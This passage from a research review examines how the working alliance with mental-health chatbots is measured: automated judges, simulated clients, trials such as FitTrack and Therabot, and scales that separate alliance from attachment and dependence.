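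Some scores labeled "working alliance" don't measure the alliance. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), which trains a therapist model, uses a "working alliance" questionnaire with items on whether the therapist shared its feelings and seemed relaxed, but none on whether therapist and client agreed on goals or tasks.

### Clients with nothing at stake

A judge can estimate how the client would probably answer the WAI, as in *DMT-CBT* (2026), or the model that played the client can answer in character. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (2024), Wang, Xiao and colleagues built simulated clients from transcripts of 300 real counselling sessions. The simulated clients read the original sessions and filled in the WAI-SR and other questionnaires in character. They gave clearly higher alliance scores to sessions already classed as high quality than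 to low-quality ones, so they can at least detect large differences.

However, the simulated clients reproduced people's problems and symptoms better than their personalities, and resistance to the therapist was among the traits they reproduced least well. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in *CARE-Bench*, which is unrelated to CARE, even after psychologists had written rules for how each simulated client should behave. Two professionals rated the clients 6.25 out of 7 for authenticity but only 4.08 for challenging the counsellor, and a client who rarely objects gives a chatbot few chances to fail. *PatientAct* (2026) lists other signs of an artificial client, such as resolving a core problem in one session or repeating the therapist's jargon.

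Newer simulations can include disagreement. In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026), twenty therapists rated twenty simulated episodes, giving average scores of 3.72 out of 5 for the realism of the rupture and 3.52 for the suitability of the repair plan. The scores are respectable, but they do not show that a real client would have rated the alliance the same way afterwards.

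Even a realistic simulated client has nothing at stake. It can agree to keep a thought diary without having to make time for it on a bad evening, and nothing happens to it between sessions unless someone writes it. Simulated clients are still valuable for finding dangerous AI behaviour without exposing patients to it, and *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) uses them for this purpose.

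The judge, the chatbot and the simulated client may also miss the same problems. In Wang, Xiao and colleagues' study, language-model therapists received alliance scores comparable to those of human therapists, although the models overused stock sympathy such as "That is really tough". If all three models treat such phrases as a sign of care, the test will not reveal that a real user finds them tiresome. Mandal and colleagues repeated their scoring with a judge from a different developer and again found MAGneT ahead. This makes bias towards a related model less likely, but both judges could still share a fault.

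### Which scores researchers have compared with real people

| Study | What the score describes | Source of the score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (CARE) | Human counselling by text | Trained language model | Clients' own WAI-SR |
| Li, Lu and colleagues | Human counselling by text | Four general models | Trained experts |
| Shi and colleagues | Human interviews by video | Interviewers and text models | Patients' answers to three related questions |
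| Chen and colleagues | Human therapy | GPT-4o-mini | Trained students |
| Badawi and colleagues | Single replies, mostly from language models | Four language-model judges | Clinical experts, but not on alliance |
| Mandal and colleagues | Generated sessions | GPT-4o | Psychologists' preferences, but not on alliance |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | Human sessions and chats with language-model therapists | Simulated clients | Quality labels, for the human sessions only |

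None of these studies compares an automated score with alliance ratings from real chatbot users, and good results in human counselling may not carry over to chatbots. A human counsellor's warmth can vary with how the work is going, but many chatbots are warm in every session, so a judge can infer less about the alliance from a chatbot's warm language.

### Checks before using an automated score

A team that wants to use such a score with its own chatbot should first have users rate a few hundred sessions on the WAI-SR, and keep those users out of any data used to build the judge. If only 100 people rate one session each, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63. The team can then run several checks:

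- Report the correlation and the error for goal, task and bond separately. Compare the error with that of giving everyone the average score, and the correlation with that of something trivial, such as session length.
- Add sympathetic phrases to the chatbot's replies and leave everything else alone. If the task score rises, the judge is rating warmth.
- Try a judge from a different developer, and keep the judge's version fixed for the whole study, just like the chatbot's.
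- Let the judge answer "not applicable". The psychiatrists who worked with Schmidgall and colleagues often did, while a judge that must always give a number will produce an alliance score for any conversation.
- Check for reverse-scored statements. The form that *Graph2Counsel* (2026) uses has two.

A study of repeated sessions also needs evidence that the judge detects change within each user. Suppose three users rate the alliance after each of two sessions. The first user's rating rises from 2 to 3, the second's from 3 to 4, and the third's from 4 to 5. The judge gives the first user 2.5 both times, the second 3.5, and the third 4.5. Across all six sessions, the judge's scores correlate with the users' ratings at 0.85, although the judge missed every user's improvement.

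Li, Lu and colleagues found that alliance barely grew over a course of counselling, but they relied on GPT-4's ratings, and a judge that cannot detect growth would have produced the same result. Agreement with human raters doesn't rule this out if the ratings are coarse. *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost* converts Gemini's ratings from a seven-point scale to a three-point scale to match those of student raters, so agreement between them cannot show whether a one-point rise on the original scale reflects a real change in alliance.

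To test for within-person agreement, a team can subtract each user's average from both the user's ratings and the judge's, and correlate what remains. CARE's data would allow this, since its clients averaged almost ten sessions each, but the correlations in the table above mix differences between clients with changes within each client over time.

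## Testing whether a stronger alliance brings benefit

People who measure the alliance with a chatbot usually hope that a stronger alliance helps users get better. Three findings could support this: users with higher scores improve more than users with lower scores, a rise in a user's score comes before that user's improvement, or a change to the chatbot that raises scores also improves outcomes. Only an experiment that changes the chatbot can show that strengthening the alliance helps. Without one, improvement could always have raised the scores, or something else could have caused both.

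### Do users with higher scores improve more?

The most detailed answer for a fully automated program comes from CanRelax, the app with a scripted coach called Lumy for adults with cancer. Schläpfer and colleagues compared users' alliance ratings in week 4 with their distress in week 10, measured by a questionnaire about anxiety and depression with scores from 0 to 45. The data came from a randomised trial in which the app had reduced distress. The researchers pooled users who got the app at once, those who got it after a ten-week wait, and a separate group who were less distressed at the start. Of 277 datasets, only 117 contained all the answers needed. Average distress among these 117 users fell from 16.2 to 11.9.

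A partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related among people who are alike in other respects. In this case, those were initial distress, sex, age and how much they expected the app to help. The correlations are negative because a stronger alliance went with lower distress.

| Alliance score in week 4 | Partial correlation with distress in week 10 | 95% confidence interval | Correlation squared |
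|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.18 | −0.35 to 0.00 | 3.2% |
| Task | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 | 4.0% |
| Goal | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 | 3.6% |
| Bond | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 | 1.0% |

The last column shows the share of the remaining differences in distress that is associated with differences in alliance, which is about 3% for the total score. Schläpfer and colleagues report about 5%, which is more than even the task score would give. A user whose alliance was one standard deviation stronger than the other factors predicted would have been at most about 1.2 points less distressed. The interval for the total score also reaches 0, so there may be no association.

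Task and goal scores were more closely related to distress than bond scores were, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also treated only the analysis of the total score as confirmatory. A ceiling effect may have weakened the relationship between bond and distress, since at least a quarter of users gave Lumy the top answer to all four bond statements. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because bond scores still varied more than task scores. Schläpfer and colleagues also suggest that a strong bond may result from feeling better.

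Two earlier studies have been cited as showing that the task score was the best predictor of outcome in programs without human support. In the first, *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention*, Haaf, Schefft and colleagues (2024) compared versions of a twelve-week online course for depression with and without weekly calls from a therapist. The second is a trial of tinnitus treatments, but *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* describes its online program as guided, so it is doubtful evidence about automation. *Measuring Alliance Toward Embodied Virtual Therapists in the Era of Automated Treatments* reports that only the bond score was correlated with outcome in an automated insomnia program with a talking avatar, though the bond statements came from a different questionnaire. Given these conflicting results,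 it is too early to tell developers that the bond doesn't matter.

The association was stronger in the pilot study of Ash, the generative chatbot. Hull and colleagues found that WAI-SR scores in week 2 accounted for 9% of the differences in depression in week 6 and 11% of the differences in anxiety. These correspond to correlations of about 0.30 and 0.33, slightly higher than the average in human therapy. However, Hull and colleagues report no adjustment for how much people had already improved by week 2, and three of the five authors were current or former employees of Ash's maker.

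### Programs with and without a human

Most meta-analyses of online treatment, including the one by Flückiger and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome, concern an alliance that involves a human. *Conceptual Invariance* cites a later meta-analysis of 20 studies of internet-based treatment, which found an average correlation of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.26), equivalent to about 4% of the differences in outcome. That meta-analysis did not compare guided programs with unguided ones. *The Alliance-Outcome Relation in Internet-Based Interventions for Psychological Disorders* (Probst, Berger and Flückiger, 2019) also starts from the alliance between therapists and patients. A user who gives a high score in such a study may be thinking of a person who reads and answers their messages.

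Even in digital programs with human support, alliance ratings are not consistently related to outcome. The review *The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses* lists several supported programs in which the two were related, including programs for obsessive compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress, but reports that multiple other studies found no relationship.

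The trial in *Conceptual Invariance* allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of program. Its 145 participants used MyCompass, a self-help program based on CBT, for seven weeks and rated their alliance with it every week. Of these participants, 57 worked alone, 44 received text messages from a clinician and 44 received video messages. The researchers tested whether the alliance's starting level or rate of change predicted depression, worry and difficulties in daily life at the end of treatment and a month later.

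Of the twelve tests in each group, four were significant in the video group and none in the text group. Among people working alone, the only significant result linked a faster rise in alliance to less worry at the end of treatment (p = 0.049), and this link had disappeared a month later. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that the alliance predicts benefit when no human is involved, though 57 people are too few to rule out a correlation as small as CanRelax's. MyCompass also consists of modules and homework, so the trial is limited evidence about conversational programs.

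### Does the alliance rise before people improve?

Few studies of automated programs measure the alliance often enough to test whether strengthening it brings benefit. CanRelax users rated it once. Hull and colleagues reported it for weeks 2 and 6, but the cross-lagged model described earlier needs three measurements. MyCompass users rated it weekly, but the only significant result among people working alone links a rise in alliance over seven weeks to lower worry at the end of that period, so worry may have fallen before the alliance rose.

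Early improvement can make the alliance look like a cause even when researchers measure it weeks before the outcome. Suppose 100 people with a distress score of 16 start using a chatbot. In the first two weeks, a stressful project at work ends for 50 of them. Their distress falls to 10, they give the chatbot some of the credit, and they rate the alliance at 4.2. The other 50 stay at 16 and rate it at 3.4. Nothing changes after that. In week 6, the people who gave higher ratings in week 2 are still six points less distressed, so the ratings predicted distress a month ahead, although the alliance had no effect on it.

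Comparing only people who were equally distressed in week 2 would remove this false association. But this adjustment can also hide a real benefit. If some users trusted the chatbot from the first day, tried an exercise because of that trust, and felt better by week 2, their early improvement is part of the alliance's effect. It is best to measure both alliance and distress several times in the first two weeks, and to report results with and without the adjustment.

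Schläpfer and colleagues acknowledge that early improvement could have influenced their users' alliance ratings. They cite evidence from human therapy that the alliance predicts outcome independently of early improvement, but neither their study nor the Ash pilot can show that this also holds for automated programs. Hull and colleagues also report that a higher alliance in week 2 predicted which participants would follow an improving course. They calculated those courses from scores that began before anyone had used Ash, so some of this improvement had already happened when participants rated the alliance.

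### Raising the alliance on purpose: FitTrack

The FitTrack trial, run in autumn 2002, is a rare case of researchers strengthening the bond for some users while keeping the rest of the program the same. Bickmore and Picard randomly assigned people who wanted to exercise more to one of three versions of a 30-day program. Everyone recorded their activity, saw charts of their progress and could read advice about walking. The control group did this through web forms. The other two groups also had a daily conversation with Laura, the animated adviser, who set exercise goals with them and followed up the next day. The non-relational Laura did only this, while the relational Laura also chatted, joked, sympathised, talked about the time since the last conversation and appeared closer on the screen.

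Of the 101 people who started, 91 completed the first week: 33 with the relational Laura, 27 with the non-relational version and 31 in the control group. According to Bickmore and colleagues, 69% were students. Those who talked to Laura filled in a slightly reworded WAI on days 7 and 27. On day 30, they could say goodbye to her with a plain "Bye" or a sentimental farewell telling her they would miss her.

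| Measure | Relational Laura | Non-relational Laura | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, day 7 (1 to 7) | 4.51 | 4.30 | |
| Bond, day 27 | 4.64 | 4.33 | |
| Task, day 27 | 5.21 | 5.11 | |
| Goal, day 27 | 4.86 | 4.86 | |
| Chose the sentimental farewell | 69% | 35% | |
| Days with over 30 minutes of activity, days 22 to 30 | 6.22 | 6.25 | 5.32 |
| Steps per day, days 22 to 30 | 9,523 | 10,435 | 9,052 |

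The relational Laura had higher bond scores, and people were keener to keep working with her. But her social skills did not noticeably increase agreement on tasks or goals, or lead to more exercise. In their responses to individual bond statements on day 27, people with the relational Laura agreed more strongly that she liked them, respected them and was concerned about their welfare, but there was no clear difference in how confident they were that she could help them.

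The evidence for the higher bond is weaker than it appears. Bickmore and Picard used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. In an ordinary two-tailed test, the day-7 difference would have a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For day 27, they report a t statistic of 2.26, but a simple comparison using their published averages and standard deviations gives only about 1.2, which would not be significant. They do not explain the discrepancy. The farewells are better evidence that Laura's manner made a difference, because the gap between 69% and 35% is large and does not depend on how people read a questionnaire.

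FitTrack's groups were also too small to rule out an effect of a stronger bond on behaviour. The true difference in active days could have been about 1.3 days in either direction. The relational Laura raised the bond score by about 0.32 standard deviations. In human therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome is 0.278. If that correlation were entirely causal and the bond affected exercise as strongly, exercise would have risen by 0.32 × 0.278, or about 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take nearly 2,000 people in each group.

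Bickmore and Picard suggest that a stronger bond may not be enough without more agreement on goals and tasks, which would require more negotiation than Laura could manage. They also mention the small groups and short trial. Later trials of relationship-seeking AI, with many more people, also found no gain in wellbeing.

Talking to either Laura may have helped the least active participants. Among 45 people who had been exercising less than 30 minutes a day, those who talked to a Laura had 5.66 active days in the final period, compared with 3.36 in the control group. The result is tentative because the researchers defined this group only after the trial had started, but it suggests that being asked about exercise every day may matter more than the agent's warmth. In interviews, people who had used the non-relational Laura also described feeling bad when they told her they couldn't exercise.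 When the conversations stopped, activity fell in all three groups, most sharply among people who had talked to the relational Laura.

### Why the Therabot trial cannot settle the matter

Therabot is a much more capable system than Laura, and its trial had a clearer clinical result. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waitlist. Therabot users received daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with it.

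Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety, and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures describe the change among the 106 people given Therabot, some of which would have happened without it. According to Psychiatric News (2025), depression scores fell by 6.13 points among people given Therabot and by 2.63 points among those on the waitlist. The difference of 3.5 points is the better estimate of the effect of access to Therabot.

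The average alliance score was 3.59, with a standard deviation of 1.27, which Heinz and colleagues call similar to outpatient psychotherapy. The trial had no group with a human therapist, so this comparison relies on scores from other studies. A summary from their research centre gives the score without its response scale, and 3.59 is above the midpoint of a five-point scale but below the midpoint of a seven-point one. The seven-point scale in the summary is for satisfaction. The alliance scale probably had five points, since *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* identifies the questionnaire as the WAI-SR, which usually has five.

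The two results together don't show that people improved because they formed an alliance. People with Therabot also had CBT exercises, daily reminders, the hope that comes with a new treatment, and a research team that stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. People on the waitlist had none of this, and any part of it could have produced the 3.5 points.

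People on a waitlist also can't rate their alliance with a chatbot they haven't used, so there are no control group scores to compare with those of Therabot users. Heinz and colleagues could at most use these data to check whether Therabot users with higher alliance scores improved more, and Schläpfer and colleagues note that Heinz and colleagues had not explored this.

An active comparison is more informative. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to assessments alone. Participants in both chatbot groups could rate their alliance with the chatbot they used. But the two chatbots differ in many ways, so if one group rated the alliance higher and improved more, the alliance would be only one possible reason for the greater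 improvement.

### What a mediation analysis can add

A mediator is a step through which a treatment has its effect. In the simplest mediation analysis, researchers divide the treatment's total effect into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here a is how much the treatment raises the alliance, and b is how much the outcome differs for each extra point of alliance among people who had the same treatment. Suppose a new version of a chatbot lowers distress by 2 points more than the old one and raises the alliance by 0.5 points more. If each extra point of alliance is associated with 1.6 points less distress among users of the same version, then a × b is 0.8, and the alliance appears to account for 0.8 of the 2 points, or 40% of the benefit.

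Users were randomly assigned to the new version, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, and a, the estimated effect of the new version on the alliance, is protected from confounding. The same isn't true of b, the estimated effect of the alliance on the outcome, because the strength of each user's alliance wasn't randomly assigned. If people who were already recovering rated the chatbot more highly, b will be too large because it will include benefits the alliance didn't cause.

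Researchers have used this method to study human support in online treatment. *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance* reports on a web program for mild to moderate depression, used with or without human guidance. The alliance with the treatment providers and adherence to the program both helped explain why guidance improved results. This is encouraging for guided programs, but the estimate of b has its usual weakness, and the alliance was strengthened by human guidance.

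Comparable analyses of chatbots are hard to find, and none seems to have come out in 2026. One difficulty is that the effect to be divided up may be small. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a recent meta-analysis, found only a small average effect on depression, and the effect varied widely between trials.

### Expectation and engagement

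People who expect a chatbot to help may rate it more favorably and also feel better because of that expectation. Schläpfer and colleagues, unusually, measured expectations. Before using CanRelax, participants answered five questions about how much they thought it would improve their symptoms and their ability to cope. Those with higher expectations later gave higher alliance scores. If expectation explained the association between alliance and distress, adjusting for it should have weakened that association. But the correlation was −0.15 after adjusting for initial distress alone, and −0.18 after also adjusting for expectation, sex and age. This does not rule out an effect of expectations that formed later, for instance after a good first week.

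Engagement is harder to deal with because it could be linked to the alliance in two ways. A user with plenty of free time may practise more, improve more and feel more at home with the chatbot, in which case free time explains both the improvement and the stronger alliance. Or a strong alliance may lead a busy user to practise, and the practice then brings the improvement. Adjusting for engagement is right in the first case, but in the second it would remove the benefit researchers are looking for.

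The data so far could mean that heavier use helps people, or that people use a chatbot more when it is helping. Hull and colleagues found that, among participants on an improving course, heavier use of Ash went with larger falls in depression and anxiety over the same two weeks. Because they measured both over the same period, people may equally have used Ash more because it was helping. In the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, alliance was related only to how often people used chatbots, not to how long their sessions lasted. A team should therefore record what people do, such as exercises completed, as well as how long they spend talking.

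Dropout makes all of this harder to interpret. The 160 people whom Schläpfer and colleagues excluded resembled the other 117 at the start, but we don't know how they got on with Lumy afterwards. The researchers think the true association may be stronger than they found, because people who disliked the app and got little from it are missing. It could also be weaker, if some people with low alliance scores left because they had recovered.

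### A trial that would separate the explanations

A better trial would change the alliance in two ways at once. Every user would fill in the same form about their difficulties, and the same rule would choose their exercises. Half the users, chosen at random, would get a warm chatbot, and the rest would get a polite but neutral one. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would hear how each exercise serves the goal they had described in their own words, while the others would get a general description of the same length. The resulting four groups would allow two separate comparisons. Warmth should mainly raise the bond, and the personal explanation should mainly raise agreement on goals and tasks.

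The rest of the design deals with the rival explanations:

- All users read the same description of the chatbot and rate their expectations before the first conversation and again after it. If the warm version raises expectations as well as the bond, the trial can't fully separate the two.
- Users rate alliance and distress every few days for two weeks and then weekly, so that researchers can see which changes first.
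- Reminders and the length of conversations are the same for everyone. The app records completed exercises, but the main analysis does not adjust for them.
- The researchers compare everyone according to the version they were assigned, and pay people to answer the final questionnaire even if they stopped using the chatbot weeks ago.
- At least one outcome does not depend on opinion, such as steps from a pedometer or days off work.

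Comparing the four groups can also test whether the alliance as a whole lowers distress, which a single comparison can't. Suppose warmth and personal explanations each raise the total alliance score by 0.3 points. If the alliance as a whole helps, both should lower distress by about the same amount. If explanations lower distress by a point and warmth has no effect, the total score is a poor guide to benefit, and a developer who raised it through warmth would be wasting effort. The reverse result would be strong evidence against the view that the bond doesn't matter.

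Such a trial would have to be large. If a personal explanation raised the task score by half a standard deviation, and CanRelax's correlation of 0.20 were entirely causal, distress would fall by about 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 3,100 people with complete data, or around 7,400 at the start if the trial lost the same share of participants as the CanRelax analysis. Most university teams could not recruit nearly that many people, but the researchers who studied Wysa invited more than 67,000 new users in a single month.

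## Telling alliance apart from attachment and dependence

The twelve WAI-SR items do not measure whether a user could stop using the chatbot. Someone who is steadily getting better with a chatbot's help can truthfully say that it respects and cares about them, but so can someone who has deleted it three times and reinstalled it each night. An alliance score therefore cannot serve as a safety measure, even if it predicts benefit well.

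For some users, a strong bond may be a warning sign of dependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited participants from social media groups for companion chatbots, so they were probably keener than most users, and relationship quality is not the same as a WAI score. But the result fits the Reddit posts described earlier, in which a strong bond combined with unhappiness about using AI often meant addiction or emotional dependence.

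### What each idea predicts

Reliance and problematic use are also useful concepts here. Reliance is regular use of a system for some purpose, as when people rely on a calendar. Problematic use means that a person has lost control of the habit, lets it crowd out other parts of life, or continues despite harm. Writers do not use these terms consistently. For example, Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, defines dependence as a felt need that may involve no loss of control or clear impairment, but ranks it as more severe than problematic use, which does involve impairment or distress.

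The five ideas are easiest to tell apart by what they predict when circumstances change. The predictions below follow from the definitions, and no study seems to have tested them together.

| | When access ends | When a human alternative is offered | When the goal is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Disappointment, then a search for another way to continue the work | The user accepts if the person would serve the goal as well | Use falls, or the user sets a new goal |
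| Attachment | Sadness and longing for this particular chatbot, even if an equally good one is available | The user may accept, but still turns to the chatbot when upset | Contact continues, because the goal was never the only reason for it |
| Reliance | Inconvenience | The user switches if the person is as quick and easy to reach | Use for that purpose stops |
| Dependence | Difficulty coping, and repeated attempts to regain access | The user refuses, or soon goes back to the chatbot | Use continues even if the user wants to reduce it |
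| Problematic use | Craving at first, though sleep or work may recover | The user keeps choosing the chatbot despite conflict with other people | Use continues despite the harm |

One user can fit several rows. Attachment is not harmful in itself, since people become attached to parents and partners. Offering a human alternative is a fair test only if the alternative is realistic. Someone may turn down a therapist with a four-month waiting list simply because they want help this week.

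### Scales for attachment to AI

Psychologists describe an adult's attachment style by two dimensions, anxiety about whether the other person cares enough and avoidance of closeness. Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, applied both to AI in the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS). They tested 20 statements on 63 young Chinese adults and kept seven, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four measure anxiety (e.g. "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection") and three measure avoidance (e.g. "I prefer not to be too close to AI").

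The two-part structure fitted the answers of another 242 people well. Cronbach's alpha was 0.69 for anxiety and 0.79 for avoidance, and the correlation between answers a month apart was 0.69 for both. These scores are too imprecise for tracking individuals. A person's anxiety score would have to move by about 1.9 points to meet the formula for reliable change, but the average score was 2.26, so an average user's score could not fall that far.

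The EHARS also measures the style of an attachment rather than its strength. A user who turns to a chatbot in distress without worrying about how it will respond would score low on both anxiety and avoidance, but so might someone who only asks it to fix spreadsheets. The scale doesn't measure dependence either. Yang and Oshio tried a statement on worrying about becoming dependent on AI, but dropped it after the factor analysis. *Beyond Overlap*, a later study, reports a single alpha of 0.82 for all seven statements. Researchers should still report anxiety and avoidance separately, since a total would mix wanting affection from AI with wanting to keep it at a distance.

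Before building the scale, Yang and Oshio asked 56 people whether AI was among those they turned to in six situations. They classified AI as a safe haven, a source of comfort in distress, for 77%. But this figure comes almost entirely from the 75% who would count on AI for advice, and only 20% wanted to be with it when upset. The study also reports that 75% used AI as a secure base, a source of support that gives people the confidence to explore. The published answers are inconsistent with that figure. Nine people would tell AI first about a success and 22 could always count on it, so at most 31 of the 56, or 55%, can have chosen either. A Neuroscience News summary rightly cautions that the findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI.

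*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a scale that comes closer to measuring the strength of a tie, because one of its dimensions is separation anxiety. In the interviews that informed the scale, nearly every participant with an emotional bond expressed strong distress at the thought of losing the AI or having their shared memories erased. However, they were only imagining the loss, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

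### Scales for dependence and problematic use

Vasiliu counted at least seven questionnaires on problematic use of chatbots. These are some of the main options, together with a newer scale, the LLM-D12:

| Scale | Statements | What they cover | Difficulty when used beside the WAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Two factors: instrumental and relational dependency | The relational part overlaps with the bond |
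| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | One factor, including discomfort without access | One score mixes emotional and behavioural reliance |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, loss of control, impairment | Criteria come from gaming disorder |
| PUCAI-6 | 6 | Preoccupation, loss of control, mood regulation, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict | Mood regulation is what a therapy chatbot is for |
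| Dependence on AI Scale | 5 | One factor, including feeling vulnerable and fear of becoming obsolete | Little about being unable to stop |

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale comes from a study of 1,040 Taiwanese adults, and the Dependence on AI Scale from one of 528 university students. The LLM-D12 has been tested in the most languages. It has six statements on instrumental dependency, which covers reliance on AI for memory, decisions and routine tasks, and six on relational dependency, all answered on a six-point scale. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) notes that English and Arabic samples both supported these two factors, with alphas above 0.85. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) reports alphas of 0.84 for instrumental dependency and 0.91 for relational dependency.

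Relational dependency reflects how far users experience the AI as socially responsive and emotionally engaging. Someone with a good working alliance would probably describe the AI that way too. This overlap could explain much of any positive correlation between bond scores and relational dependency, so the correlation would not show that strong bonds make people dependent.

Questionnaires in this field often mix different constructs. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and compared what each was meant to measure with what its questions covered. Of six studies about emotional dependence, four used questions mainly about addictive behaviour and only one used questions mainly about emotional dependence. One questionnaire combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always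 prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". A person could agree with the last two because they like ChatGPT and find it useful. Another study used seven statements from a scale for fast food addiction.

A deeper worry, shared by Dagnino and colleagues and by Vasiliu, is that most of these scales take their criteria from gaming, smartphone or social media addiction, which presupposes that problematic chatbot use works in the same way. Researchers who ask only about craving, tolerance and withdrawal are unlikely to discover that the problem takes a different form.

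Distress may also come before dependence. Vasiliu describes a study that followed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, in which the proportion classed as dependent on AI rose from about 17% to 24% over a semester. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Users of therapy chatbots are often distressed from the start, so a team that finds more dependence among its users than in the general population cannot assume that its chatbot caused it.

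No published study seems to report a correlation between the WAI and any of these scales or the EHARS. A team measuring one should use the PUCAI-6 and report each item separately, because a user who is being helped may well say that the chatbot improves their mood but has much less reason to report losing control or neglecting other people.

### Do these bonds count as attachment?

Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues published a critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that people can form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Involvement with AI varied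 widely, and there was no single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

The reviewers applied the strict definition from classic attachment theory, in which a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, explores more confidently because of it, and suffers when separated from it. Liking, frequent use and a sense of company are not enough. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app, but people can feel supported by a helpline without becoming attached to it.

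The records of the review's original database search did not survive, so the team checked every included source against published records. It dropped a dissertation and a technical survey, and added a study it had overlooked. The final set of ten peer-reviewed studies and two preprints is not exhaustive and covers work only up to 2025. The conclusion is also about missing evidence, since a study that never observes users under stress or apart from their chatbot could not establish attachment even if every user were attached.

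*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, predicting that companions will provoke unusually strong attachment and also make users want to look after them. The prediction comes from theory, and the paper acknowledges that only scattered findings support it so far. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* interprets its participants' distress as a sign of genuine attachment processes.

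Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay, users described grief, anger and a sense of loss, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal. These reactions don't by themselves show dependence, since people also grieve for friends they did not depend on, and customers get angry when a company removes a feature they paid for. According to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion*, a systematic review of such cases, the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder.

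Some researchers argue that chatbot use can become an addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose a behavioural addiction framework, though their article is a viewpoint, not a new study. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, describe three types of addiction: escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Only companionship clearly centres on a relationship with the chatbot. If this division is right, some people could lose control of their use while giving the chatbot a modest bond score.

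An experiment could settle much of the dispute about attachment. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) requires evidence that the tie is selective. If a matched stranger could replace the partner without consequence, the partner is not an attachment figure. Researchers must then create conditions in which attachment would make a difference. For example, they can use a stressful task to test whether the partner serves as a safe haven, or an uncertain environment where exploring has some downside to test whether the partner serves as a secure base.

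Researchers could ask people who have used a companion chatbot for three months to give a speech to a critical audience, then randomly assign each person to talk to their own companion or an unfamiliar one. Both companions would run on the same model and have the same notes about the person, so that better advice from the familiar one could not explain a difference. If people calmed down faster with their own companion, that would be good evidence that it serves as a safe haven. If they calmed down equally fast with either, the comfort would come from the conversation rather than from a bond with a particular character.

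To show that people can have a distinct addiction to chatbots, researchers would need to follow users over time and find that losing control over chatbot use leads to harm that earlier depression, loneliness or general internet use does not explain.

### Why heavy use is not enough

The number of hours someone uses a conversational AI, which every provider already records, does not show whether they are dependent on it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. In Yang and Oshio's study, people with more attachment anxiety towards AI did not use it more often (a correlation of −0.03), although the researchers had expected them to.

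Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who spent about two hours a day talking to five virtual lovers on ChatGPT, modelled on one idol. His sleep and work suffered, although many people spend more time than he did with chatbots because their jobs require it. His treatment allowed him to keep using ChatGPT, but he and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two caring sister figures and to exclude love as a theme. He improved over the next ten days. This is one case with a short follow-up, but it suggests that the chatbot's role mattered more than the hours he spent with it.

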